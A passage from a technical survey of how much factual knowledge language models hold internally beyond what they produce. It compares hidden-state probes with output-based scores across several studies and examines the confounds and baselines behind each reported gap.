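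A rough calculation suggests how much two relations would have to differ for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Each relation has about 430 questions per model. If the probe's lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a guess, but a reasonable one for a quantity between −1 and 1, then the difference between two relations' average leads is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. With an external K of 0.5, that is about 11 percentage points of relative gap. Llama's gap averaged only 14% over all four relations, so the order of its relations could easily be noise. It would be better evidence if the same relation came first in all three models, but that would happen by chance 1 time in 16.

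The choice of model matters far more. Gemma's average gap on the same four relations was 57%, while Qwen3-32B's was 12.5% in a smaller run with fewer sampled answers.

### Why only four relations?

Gekhman and colleagues started with the 24 relations in EntityQuestions and excluded 19 because their answers were easy to guess or ambiguous.

| Decision | Relations |
|---|---|
| Used | spouse, manufacturer, record label, author |
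| Left out to save computation | child |
| Left out as easy to guess | occupation, type of music, country of a place, capital, language of a work, playing position, country of origin |
| Left out as ambiguous | birthplace, place of death, place of education, location (two versions), headquarters, place of founding, founder, owner, creator, performer, what someone is famous for |

How easy an answer is to guess depends on how many answers are possible and how often the same answer recurs. Picking one of *n* equally likely answers takes log₂ *n* bits of information, so a capital city (about 200 candidates) takes 7.6 bits and a spouse (about 8.2 billion people) takes 33. Real answers are not equally likely, which lowers both figures.

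Relations with guessable answers could create a spurious gap. The probe learns from labelled answers, so it could learn which occupations are common and then outperform external scores, which use no labels. Gekhman and colleagues ran a check to see whether the probe had memorised its training examples, and the results also suggest that it did not gain this advantage on their four relations. They trained six classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, without the network's later processing. These scored between 49.1% and 50.9% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while the probe scored 64.0%. The wording alone therefore reveals little about the correct answer on average, but the check could have missed a clue confined to one relation. For instance, if a few large companies account for many of the record labels, their names would be good guesses.

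Product names often contain the maker's name, which complicates the results for manufacturers. The researchers removed questions that contained the gold answer, but the question about the Volvo B58 stayed in because its gold answer is "Volvo Buses". The model generated "Volvo", and the researchers suspect that it copied the word from the question. Such copying raises the external scores even when the model doesn't know the fact.

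Birthplaces are hard to guess but ambiguous. If the gold answer is Munich and the model generates Bavaria, that output is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, yet K requires every candidate answer to be labeled right or wrong.

The gap for birthplaces, occupations and countries is untested, and it could be smaller or larger than for the four relations. Answers that are easy to guess raise the external K, which leaves less room for a gap. But a model that guesses common occupations will do badly on people with unusual ones, and those facts might show a large gap. The probe also might not work on a fifth relation, since the researchers trained it on the same four where it succeeded.

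### Restricting a model to valid answers

Behavioural tests cover many more relations. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on two datasets: YAGO-QA, with 19,137 general questions on 50 relations, and KAMEL, with 12,200 more specialised questions on 122 relations.

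They were concerned that graders reject correct answers because of their wording. A dataset may list the owner of a Paris metro station as "RATP Group", for example, while the model gives the company's full French name. Their method, retrieval-constrained decoding, prevents this by controlling what the model can write:

1. For a question about a given relation, a program looks up every object that the relation has in a knowledge base. For "voice type", these are all the voice types recorded for any singer. Each object has exactly one permitted name, its Wikipedia title.
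2. The program arranges these names in a prefix tree, in which names that begin with the same tokens share a branch.
3. The model answers the question, but at each step it can choose only tokens that continue a name in the tree. After completing a name it can stop, or write a separator and begin another.

Some questions have several correct answers, so the researchers scored the results with F1. Precision P is the share of the model's answers that are correct, recall R is the share of the correct answers that the model gave, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Every relation counts equally in the scores.

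The constraint raised the F1 of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3% to 46.0% on YAGO-QA and from 8.7% to 32.0% on KAMEL. The gains varied widely across relations. Voice type, season, instrument, cause of death and "member of" scored zero when the model wrote freely and improved under the constraint, with voice type reaching 45.3%. Country of citizenship and parent astronomical body (the body that a moon or planet orbits) scored high with and without the constraint.

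As with Hits@k, gains from constrained decoding don't count as hidden knowledge, because the method uses only the model's output probabilities. A relation that gains a lot from constrained decoding might have no gap between a probe and P(True).

### Recovered knowledge or fewer answers to guess from?

The score of zero for voice type can't be a fair measure of what the model knows. KAMEL has about 100 questions per relation, and a model that answered "soprano" every time would probably get some of them right. More likely, the model's answers never matched the exact wording in the dataset.

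Exact matching can also distort comparisons between relations. When Gekhman and colleagues checked their grader, they found that exact matching would have recognised 40% of the correct answers about record labels but only 19% of those about manufacturers. Ranking relations by exact match would partly reflect how many ways there are to write a company's name.

The 45.3% is no better as an estimate of recovered knowledge, because there are few voice types and they depend on the singer's sex. Suppose half of the women in the dataset are sopranos and half of the men are tenors. A model that inferred each singer's sex from the first name and answered "soprano" for women and "tenor" for men would score 50% without having stored any singer's voice type. The constraint would help by ruling out every answer that isn't a voice type in the expected spelling.

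An experiment on YAGO-QA by El Hamdani and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They built a tree of 3.6 million names covering all the relations, rather than listing only the objects of one relation, so the tree fixes the spelling but hardly narrows the choice.

| F1 on YAGO-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| Any of 3.6 million names | 29.1% | 35.8% |
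| Only names that fit the relation | 33.0% | 46.0% |

The long list accounts for 8.3 of the 12.2 points gained by the smaller model (about two thirds) and 3.5 of the 13.7 gained by the larger one (about a quarter). Most of the larger model's gain appeared only when the list was restricted to answers of the right kind.

A shorter list can also correct an answer's wording, so guessing doesn't explain all of that remainder. When asked who first broadcast the series "Doom Patrol", the model wrote a sentence naming DC Universe and, later, HBO Max. The dataset's answer is "DC Universe (streaming service)". A list for all relations may also contain the fictional DC Universe of the comics, which the model could select by stopping before "(streaming service)". A list of broadcasters would exclude that entry. In other cases, the constraint changed the answer itself. For example, the model's answer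 for the language of one Indian television series changed from Punjabi, which was wrong, to Hindi, which was right. A single change like that could be a recovered fact or a lucky guess.

Two comparisons suggest that the gains are not mostly luck. A model with 135 million parameters, restricted to the same short lists, scored only 2.5% on YAGO-QA, below the 5.1% from always giving the most common answer for each relation, so the lists alone do not produce high scores. On KAMEL, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B both scored 8.7% without the constraint, but 17.6% and 32.0% with it. If the gains came only from easier guessing, two models that started level should have gained about the same. The 70B model must contain more relevant information, though this could include which answers are plausible for which names as well as the facts themselves.

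Always giving the most common answer scores 3.4% on KAMEL, but that is an average over 122 relations, and a few of them are much easier. For a relation like voice type, a better baseline is always giving the most common answer for that relation, or better still, the most common answer for each sex. K avoids much of this difficulty because the internal and external scores rank the same list of candidates, so a shorter list helps both.

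### Names and founding dates

Different facts about the same entity can appear in text at very different rates, which the previous section did not consider because it treated popularity as a property of the entity. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured this difference for names and founding years. The "probes" are 1,400 factual questions, not classifiers, and Li put them to 201 models, including frontier ones. For 292 of the questions, Li compared recognition rates (how often models gave the right answer) by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity.

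| Language editions | Questions | Names | Founding or opening years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 0.299 | 0.259 | 0.040 |
| 6–15 | 127 | 0.614 | 0.533 | 0.081 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 0.728 | 0.473 | 0.255 |

Li's explanation is that texts about a famous bridge all repeat its name, while few give the year it opened. Fame therefore adds many more repetitions of the name than of the year.

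The table supports only part of this. Names and years improve by similar amounts between the first two rows (0.315 and 0.274). They diverge only in the last row, which is based on 39 questions. If about half of those are about years, the rate of 0.473 could be off by roughly 0.15 either way, so the apparent fall from 0.533 may not be real.

The selection of questions may also matter. Li sorted them into seven difficulty levels by which of six reference models could answer them. Nearly all the Wikidata questions fell into the five hardest levels, which contain only questions that a reference model with 7.6 billion parameters got wrong. The questions about famous entities in the last row are therefore ones that a fairly capable small model had failed to answer, and those entities may not be typical of famous entities.

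The kind of subject matters at least as much as whether the answer is a name or a year. Among entities covered by equally many language editions, the recognition rate was 0.20 higher than expected for the founding years of journals and 0.31 lower for those of towns and other places. Li suggests that bibliographies are full of journals' publication data, whereas a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its article. A single relation such as "founded in" can therefore include both easy and hard facts, which an average over the relation would hide.

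Models also make more confident errors about years. They gave wrong answers, rather than declining to answer, to 37% to 47% of the questions about years but to under 1% of those about capitals. An uncertain model can always produce a year because any four-digit number looks like a reasonable answer. Guessing the right founding year is not especially easy, though, since Li estimates about 500 plausible years, or 9 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for a capital.

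Li measured only the models' answers, so the missing years may be absent from the models or merely hard to recall. The results give another reason to prefer counts of joint mentions, as in *LMEnt*, to page views. If hidden knowledge is concentrated in rare facts, it should also appear in obscure facts about famous entities.

### Asking in reverse

The direction of the question matters even for the same fact. A model may know that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which band played its first gig there. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2024) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. Many researchers took this to mean that the models had never learned the link in the other direction. Later work attributed the failure to training on left-to-right prediction, the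 dynamics of learning, or an imbalance in the order in which texts mention things.

Calderon and colleagues tested both directions in WikiProfile. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one, which is often the title of the page. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it has encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. All 13 models except Gemini-2.5-Flash do worse in reverse.

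Combining these rates with the 65% of encoded facts that GPT-5 recalls in both directions gives an approximate breakdown of its encoded facts:

| | Reverse question answered | Reverse question failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question answered** | 65% | 18% |
| **Direct question failed** | 9% | 8% |

GPT-5 recalls about 27% of its encoded facts in only one direction and fails in both directions for 8%. So it can recall more than three quarters of the facts that WikiProfile classes as encoded but not recalled when the question is asked in the right direction. It recalls about twice as many facts only in the direct form as it does only in reverse. These two groups partly cancel out, leaving the nine-point difference between direct and reverse recall.

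The true effect of direction may be larger, because the reverse questions contain extra help. For example, the direct question asks at which event "There's Still Tomorrow" premiered, and the answer is the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films premiered at that festival, so the reverse question asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there, and the director's name is a strong clue by itself. The researchers also discarded 31.5% of the remaining facts when they checked that the two questions formed a valid pair and were not trivial, so the benchmark contains only facts that work well in both directions.

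For the same reason, K would be difficult to measure in reverse for three of the four relations in *Inside-Out*. A company makes many products, a label signs many musicians and an author may write many books. Marriage is the exception, because the question has the same form from either side. When Gekhman and colleagues separated training from test data, they therefore had to make sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round. A study could ask about each couple from both sides and compare the gaps, for example when one spouse is much more famous than the other.

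### Recognising an answer without producing it

Calderon and colleagues reasoned that if a model had stored a fact in only one direction, it should do poorly on the reverse question in any format, so they made the same questions multiple-choice, with four options. The disadvantage disappeared, with reverse questions easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Guessing can't explain this, because a model that recalled the answer as often as GPT-5 does, and otherwise picked an option at random, would still score almost seven points lower on reverse questions than on direct ones.

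They conclude from this that models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The result shows that models can often recognise an answer they do not produce, but it is weaker evidence about how models store the fact.

A model can answer a reverse question without the reverse association if the right answer is among the options. In the Love and Money example, the reverse question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. To answer without options, the model has to get from Paterson to Love and Money. If "Love and Money" is listed as an option, the model can instead start from that name, recall who formed the band, and check the names against the question. This uses the direct association, which the model may have stored without storing the reverse one.

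The definition of an encoded fact doesn't settle whether a model lacks the reverse link or fails to recall it, because both encoding questions ask for the later entity and so test only the direct order. A fact counts as encoded even if the reverse link doesn't exist, and a failure on the reverse question then automatically counts as a failure of recall.

Some wrong options in reverse questions are also easy to eliminate. In the question about Paterson's band, one of the three wrong options is "Friends Again", which the question mentions as the musicians' former band. By contrast, the wrong options for the direct question include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were founding members of Love and Money but did not play bass. If many pairs of questions are like this one, reverse questions would be easier in multiple choice for reasons unrelated to memory.

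Thinking before answering reduces GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model had stored the answer and needed help to recall it. The result also fits the model having stored the fact in only one direction, because a model that thinks can list some Scottish bands of the period and check the line-up of each.

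The same ambiguity affects internal scores, because a probe scores a proposed answer and so also tests recognition. Gekhman and colleagues found no correct answer among 1,000 samples for 56% of their questions. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one although the model never generated it in those samples. Some of these may be facts that the network can confirm when given the answer but cannot recall from the subject alone. They would still be hidden knowledge if no external score ranked the answers equally well, but better sampling would not necessarily produce them.

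Training a model on invented facts stated in only one order would separate the two interpretations. If the model then picked the right option for reverse questions but could not produce the answer without options, that would show that multiple-choice success does not require a link in both directions. Training a probe on the same model would show whether internal scores can also be high for facts it learned in only one direction.

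## Does the gap grow with the difficulty of the question?

The gap should be largest on questions of medium difficulty, where the model has some information about the answer but too little to produce it reliably. If the model knows a fact thoroughly, its internal and external scores both rank the right answer first, so there is no gap. There should also be no gap if it never learned the fact, because it has no information on which to base either score.

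A simple calculation shows how the gap changes with difficulty. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart. The expected K is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose also that the internal score always separates the curves by twice as much as the external score.

| External *d* | External K | Internal K | Gap |
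|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fact absent) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 (fact well known) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

This is only an expectation, and it can fail on the hardest questions. A right answer that the model never samples ranks near the bottom of the candidates by answer probability, so its K is close to 0, while a probe that has learned nothing still gets about 0.5. Comparing the two would show a large gap even if the model had no hidden knowledge.

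### Thirty answers to each question

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, broke down a probe's performance by the pattern of a model's answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions as follows:

- consistently correct: at least half of the answers are right;
- consistently incorrect: one wrong answer makes up at least half;
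- two competing answers: a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by at most five;
- many answers: more than ten different answers appear;
- refusal: the model declines to answer at least half the time.

They then used a probe to choose the answer from the 30 samples, and compared its choice with greedy decoding and a majority vote. They used three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia questions), Math (word problems) and Winobias (identifying who a pronoun refers to in sentences that invite occupational stereotypes). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct, in the order greedy / majority / probe. A dash marks patterns with fewer than 30 test questions.

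| Pattern | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Mostly correct | 88 / 99 / 89 | 87 / 100 / 96 | 91 / 96 / 89 |
| Two competing answers | 32 / 50 / 78 | – | – |
| Many answers, right one sampled | 23 / 38 / 56 | – | – |
| Consistently incorrect, right one sampled | 11 / 0 / 53 | 10 / 0 / 82 | 18 / 0 / 54 |
| Refusal | 6 / 0 / 28 | – | – |
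| Many answers, right one never sampled | 1 / 0 / 0 | – | – |
| Consistently incorrect, right one never sampled | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| All questions | 63 / 67 / 71 | 55 / 57 / 70 | 77 / 77 / 79 |

One of the questions the model consistently answered incorrectly asks which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", only once, but the probe picked "Blaenavon".

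The probe gains almost nothing over greedy decoding where the model is mostly right, and 33 to 46 points on TriviaQA where the right answer is in the minority or level with a wrong one. The gains are smaller in the other three models, and in the base version of Mistral, which has had no instruction tuning, they mostly disappear. These are the probe's gains over greedy decoding on TriviaQA, in percentage points:

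| Pattern | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | −7 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Two competing answers | +6 | +46 | +22 | +17 |
| Many answers, right one sampled | 0 | +33 | +8 | +24 |
| Consistently incorrect, right one sampled | +24 | +42 | +29 | +31 |
| All questions | −1 | +8 | +2 | +4 |

### How much of this the sorting produces

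Only the upper end of the results is informative, although they look like the expected peak. When the right answer is not among the 30 samples, no selection method can find it, so the probe's score of zero on those questions is not evidence about what the model has stored.

Sorting questions by the model's own answers also favors the probe on the harder patterns. Greedy decoding and sampling use the same probabilities, so a question with few right samples will nearly always have a wrong greedy answer. Majority voting scores zero when one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. Any method that sometimes picks something other than the most common answer will therefore look better on these questions and worse on the mostly correct ones, as the base models' losses of 3 and 7 points illustrate.

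Even picking at random between the different answers, ignoring how often each appeared, could do well here. It would get the Welsh town right half the time, about as often as the probe succeeds on consistently incorrect questions in TriviaQA. But it would be right at most about half the time on mostly correct questions, where the probe reaches 89%, so the probe does have information about which answer is right. The gain over all questions, between −1 and +8 points on TriviaQA, is a better measure of how much information it has, because it does not depend on how the questions are sorted. Sorting them by an independent measure of difficulty, such as the success rate of other models, would also avoid the problem.

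### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues added the gold answer by hand, which let them test questions where sampling had not produced it. This is how they found the 9% of questions mentioned earlier, where the probe ranked the gold answer first even though the model had never generated it.

A stricter count gives 7.2%. It includes only questions where no sampled answer was correct in any wording, the gold answer had a probability below 1%, and K* was 1. The probability condition should exclude almost no questions, because an answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 4 times in 100,000. The first condition may instead explain the lower figure, if the 9% includes questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where the model generated "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

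Luck cannot explain these successes, because the models produced about 220 different wrong answers per question about spouses, and a random ordering would rarely put the gold answer first. However, the gold answer is the only candidate the model didn't write, and the probe's correct training examples all matched the dataset's wording exactly. The probe might therefore favor names written in that style, although the word-based classifiers described earlier found no such clue.

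The 9% is about one in six of the questions for which every sample was wrong (56% of the total), and the 7.2% is about one in eight. On the rest of these questions, the probe also put a wrong answer first. The following percentages of all questions show how the models differ:

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer is among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |
| The probe picks a right answer from the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
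| The probe picks a right answer once the gold one is added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |

Adding the gold answer helps Mistral three times as much as Gemma (11.9 points against 3.9), although Gemma had the largest relative gap in K. Even when the gold answer is always available, the probe selects a wrong answer for an average of 68% of questions. For some of these questions, the samples already included a right answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed it, which is plausible with 1,000 attempts.

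*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) finds a similar limit with a different kind of probe. This probe uses the hidden state just before the answer begins, so it gets no help from a proposed answer in the model's input. To succeed, it had to rank the first token of the right answer above up to eight alternatives from the same relation. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it succeeded on 27% to 31% of the PopQA questions where the model favored a wrong first token. A control probe with randomised labels succeeded on 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine. The probe therefore failed on about 70% of the errors, and some of its successes were due to chance.

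Ruscio and Thompson found that the remaining 30% are not near misses. When they raised the right token's support in the final hidden state to the level typical of successful answers, it became the top choice in 83% to 92% of all failures. They then used the logit lens to compare pairs of failures that began equally far from success. Those in which an intermediate layer already favored the right token recovered less often, by 7 to 16 points.

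A question's difficulty also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study whose false statements included one about zebras flying. For the model OPT-6.7B, the probe's best accuracy was 71% on such ready-made statements and 64% on sentences the model had generated itself. Studies with implausible wrong answers tend to overestimate how much a model knows internally on hard questions.

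### Newer models across four datasets

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test in newer models. The study used two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and four sets of factual questions. For questions with both right and wrong answers among ten samples, it measured how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The external score is how often each answer appears among the samples.

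| Dataset | Qwen accuracy | Qwen probe | Qwen frequency | Ministral accuracy | Ministral probe | Ministral frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.743 | 0.706 | 66% | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.587 | 0.610 | 37% | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.700 | 0.683 | 21% | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.561 | 0.512 | 6% | 0.555 | 0.533 |

Both scores are close to chance on SimpleQA, the hardest dataset, as expected from the floor argument, but the gap does not peak at medium difficulty. The probe and answer frequency differ by at most 0.05 in every case. SimpleQA is the only dataset where the probe scores higher in both models, and that lead is within or close to the margin of error.

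When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose from 32 samples, it did between 3.4 points worse and 0.9 points better than a majority vote. The probe in *Inside-Out* beat majority voting by only 1.7 points on average, so the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

The gap may be larger than this test shows, for three reasons. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, so its decline on the other datasets may be partly due to unfamiliar questions. Its training data also pooled answers from many questions, a method that Gekhman and colleagues avoided. Finally, the comparison leaves out every question on which all ten samples were wrong, and *Inside-Out* found its most striking cases among such questions.

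The same probe looks far better when all of Qwen's TriviaQA answers are pooled, with an AUROC of 0.948, but much of that success comes from recognising which questions are hard. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sorted questions into categories with average accuracies of 62%, 33% and 20%. A probe predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than the best baseline built on the prompt, and 2.5 points worse than it among obscure items. Both differences were within the noise.

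*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. The probe ordered 71% of 237 pairs correctly, but a classifier given only the words the model had written so far ordered 76%.

### Errors that never vary

A question can also be hard in the sense that the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors with errors that vary between samples. It calls an error consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all have the same meaning. The AUROC ranges below cover four models on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning.

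| Detector | Varying errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.91–0.96 | 0.79–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.68–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91–0.92 | 0.44–0.52 |

The probe does worse on consistent errors than on varying ones, but its lead over the best output-based score grows from at most 0.05 to between 0.07 and 0.15. The same happens on a second dataset of science questions. The lead grows mostly because semantic entropy cannot work when every sample agrees. Against P(True) alone, the probe's lead on TriviaQA is about the same for both kinds of error (0.05 to 0.13 for varying errors, 0.07 to 0.15 for consistent ones).

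These figures measure how well a probe spots a wrong answer, which it might do without any trace of the right one. Detection can also fail seriously. Xi and colleagues' probe gave an average score of 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, but only 0.57 where the model's choice changed with the order, although accuracy there was ten times higher. Detectors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 for LLaMA on errors driven by strong associations.

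This kind of difficulty matters more in larger models. Tan and colleagues studied nine Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

### Hard to recall or hard to work out

A question may be difficult because the fact is hard to recall or because the answer takes several steps. Nearly all the evidence on factual questions concerns recall, using single-step questions such as who made a bus or who married whom. Calderon and colleagues found that the difficulty for frontier models is mostly retrieval. Small models often lack the fact.

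TriviaQA is a less pure test of memory. One of Orgad and colleagues' examples of two competing answers asks which letter appears in no US state name. Mistral gave the correct answer, Q, 15 times and X 15 times. A model could rule out X by going through the names and finding Texas, so the question tests searching as well as memory.

Their other two datasets hardly test factual recall. Yet on questions the model consistently answered incorrectly, the probe's gain was 72 points in Math, compared with 42 in TriviaQA and 36 in Winobias. A gap between a probe and a generated answer can therefore arise even when the model isn't failing to retrieve a stored fact. In a word problem, for example, the probe may detect an error in the working.

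Xi and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-14B's reasoning on TriviaQA mentioned the gold answer before the model gave its final answer. The model was right 89% of the time when its reasoning mentioned the gold answer and 20% of the time when it didn't. As a rough estimate from these rates, the reasoning never mentioned the gold answer for about 70% of the wrong answers. For the other 30%, the model mentioned it but then gave a different answer.

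## How much of the gap depends on the answer format?

A model may accept the right answer when someone proposes it, even if its reasoning never mentions that answer. Researchers use four main methods to get facts out of a model, and these require different things of it.

| Format | What the model receives | What it has to do | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | A question | Produce every token of the answer | Close to zero for names |
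| Completion | The text before the answer in its source | Produce every token, with more cues | Close to zero, unless the text gives the answer away |
| Judging | A question and a proposed answer | Decide whether the answer is correct | 50% |
| Multiple choice | A question and labelled options | Compare the options and output one label | 25% with four options |

### Producing an answer and judging one

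To name the capital of Australia, a model has to rank the first token of "Canberra" above the first token of every alternative, including "Sydney", and then finish the name. If the question is whether Canberra is the capital, the name is already in the input, so the model can use what it has stored about Canberra as well as about Australia, and it only has to choose between "yes" and "no". It may therefore answer "yes" even when its association between Australia and Canberra is too weak for it to generate "Canberra" instead of "Sydney".

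Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked how well models could judge and generate facts during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, wrote ten sentences stating each one, and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. Every model improved at judging the facts before it improved at generating them, and for a time the models could judge facts well above chance while generating almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

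This suggests that rare facts might show a large gap because a model trains on them a few times and then on a great deal of other text. The evidence is indirect because the researchers added the facts by fine-tuning the models after their original training.

Frontier models show a similar progression. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither generate nor judge answers about the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage, they could judge answers but not reliably generate them, and they could do both for the facts with the most coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 generated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

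Accepting the right answer is weak evidence that a model knows it unless the model also rejects wrong ones. When the researchers changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models generated the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones. K avoids this problem because the right answer has to score higher than the wrong ones.

### How much P(True) recovers

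The probe in *Inside-Out* also judges a supplied answer, so its lead over the answer probability reflects both the benefit of judging an answer and that of access to hidden states. P(True) helps separate the two because it judges the same answer using only output probabilities. For the Volvo B58, the K value for P(True) is two fifths of the way from that of the answer probability to that of the probe.

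P(True) was always the best external score, so Llama's average gap of 14% means that P(True) reached about 88% of the probe's K (1/1.14). Most of the knowledge that would look hidden in Llama, judging by how readily it produces answers, can therefore be measured by proposing an answer and reading the probability of "correct". In Gemma, P(True) reached only about 64% of the probe's K. The prompt does not seem to explain the difference, because Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on the prompt that asks for a verdict and found similar performance.

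This information is hard to use. Someone has to supply the right answer, and for more than half of the questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The exact probability also matters more than the verdict. In the Volvo example, P(True) is above 0.9 for "BMW" and "BMW Group" as well as both right answers, so a user who saw only the verdicts would see all four marked as true. Asking the models to state a numerical score instead worked poorly in early experiments.

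It is unknown how well P(True) would work for choosing among sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with majority voting and answer probability on that task, but not with P(True), their best external score.

### Reading a choice from inside the model

A model answering a multiple-choice question doesn't have to produce a name, but it must connect an option to its letter. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) tried to read a model's choice before it reaches the output, using attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. The larger the dot product of a token's query and an earlier token's key, the more the head copies from the earlier token.

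Their query-key score works as follows:

1. The prompt contains the question, four options labelled A to D, and two extra options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct. It ends with "Answer:".
2. For a given head, the researchers take the query at the last token of the prompt and the key at the line break after each option, where the model has already processed the whole option.
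3. The score of option *i* is the dot product $q_N^\top k_{t_i}$, where *N* is the position of the last token and *tᵢ* that of the line break. They compute it before the model adds information about word position, so that the score depends on content more than on distance.
4. The option with the highest score is the head's choice.

The researchers picked the head that was most accurate on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The best heads were in the middle layers. This table gives the accuracy of the model's own choice, followed by that of the head, when the prompt contains no worked examples:

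| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 / 61.0 | 54.9 / 70.6 | 33.5 / 60.9 | 46.6 / 52.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.3 / 74.5 | 82.0 / 87.6 | 82.5 / 82.1 | 44.3 / 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9 / 75.9 | 88.9 / 91.3 | 69.5 / 85.2 | 18.9 / 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.8 / 79.4 | 83.4 / 94.7 | 74.7 / 86.7 | 62.9 / 78.8 |

The largest gains are not on factual questions. MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, is the benchmark closest to a test of knowledge. The head's lead on it ranges from −0.8 to 5.6 points across eight Llama 3 and 3.1 models. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension. In HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and in HaluDialogue it picks the best reply in a conversation.

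The largest gain, 49.8 points, also reflects an unusually low baseline. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.9% on HaluDialogue, below the 25% it would have scored by always answering "A", probably because it often chose one of the two extra options. Picking the head by its accuracy on the first 5% of the questions guards against this, because a head that favored those options would have scored badly on them.

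### A wrong letter or a missing fact

An MMLU question asks which singer appeared in the 1992 film *A League of Their Own*, and the right option is B, Madonna. A model might identify Madonna and still output "A" because it is biased toward that letter. It would probably answer correctly if it could write the name. A model that fails to recall the fact would answer incorrectly in free generation but might choose correctly when the name is among the options. Both failures can make an internal score look better than the output, but only the second is a failure of factual recall.

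Tulchinskii and colleagues found evidence that the first kind is common. They built a task that needs no factual knowledge: the model must pick the option that repeats a word from the question. Query-key scores improved on the models' own choices by up to 60% on this task, so a large gap can arise even when the model has no facts to recall. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 20 best heads was at least 99.5% accurate on the English version.

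Correcting the output closes most of the gap on the real benchmarks too. A method called PriDe estimates how strongly a model prefers each letter, whatever the option says, and removes that preference from the output probabilities. Another remedy is to put five solved questions in the prompt. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, are:

| | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
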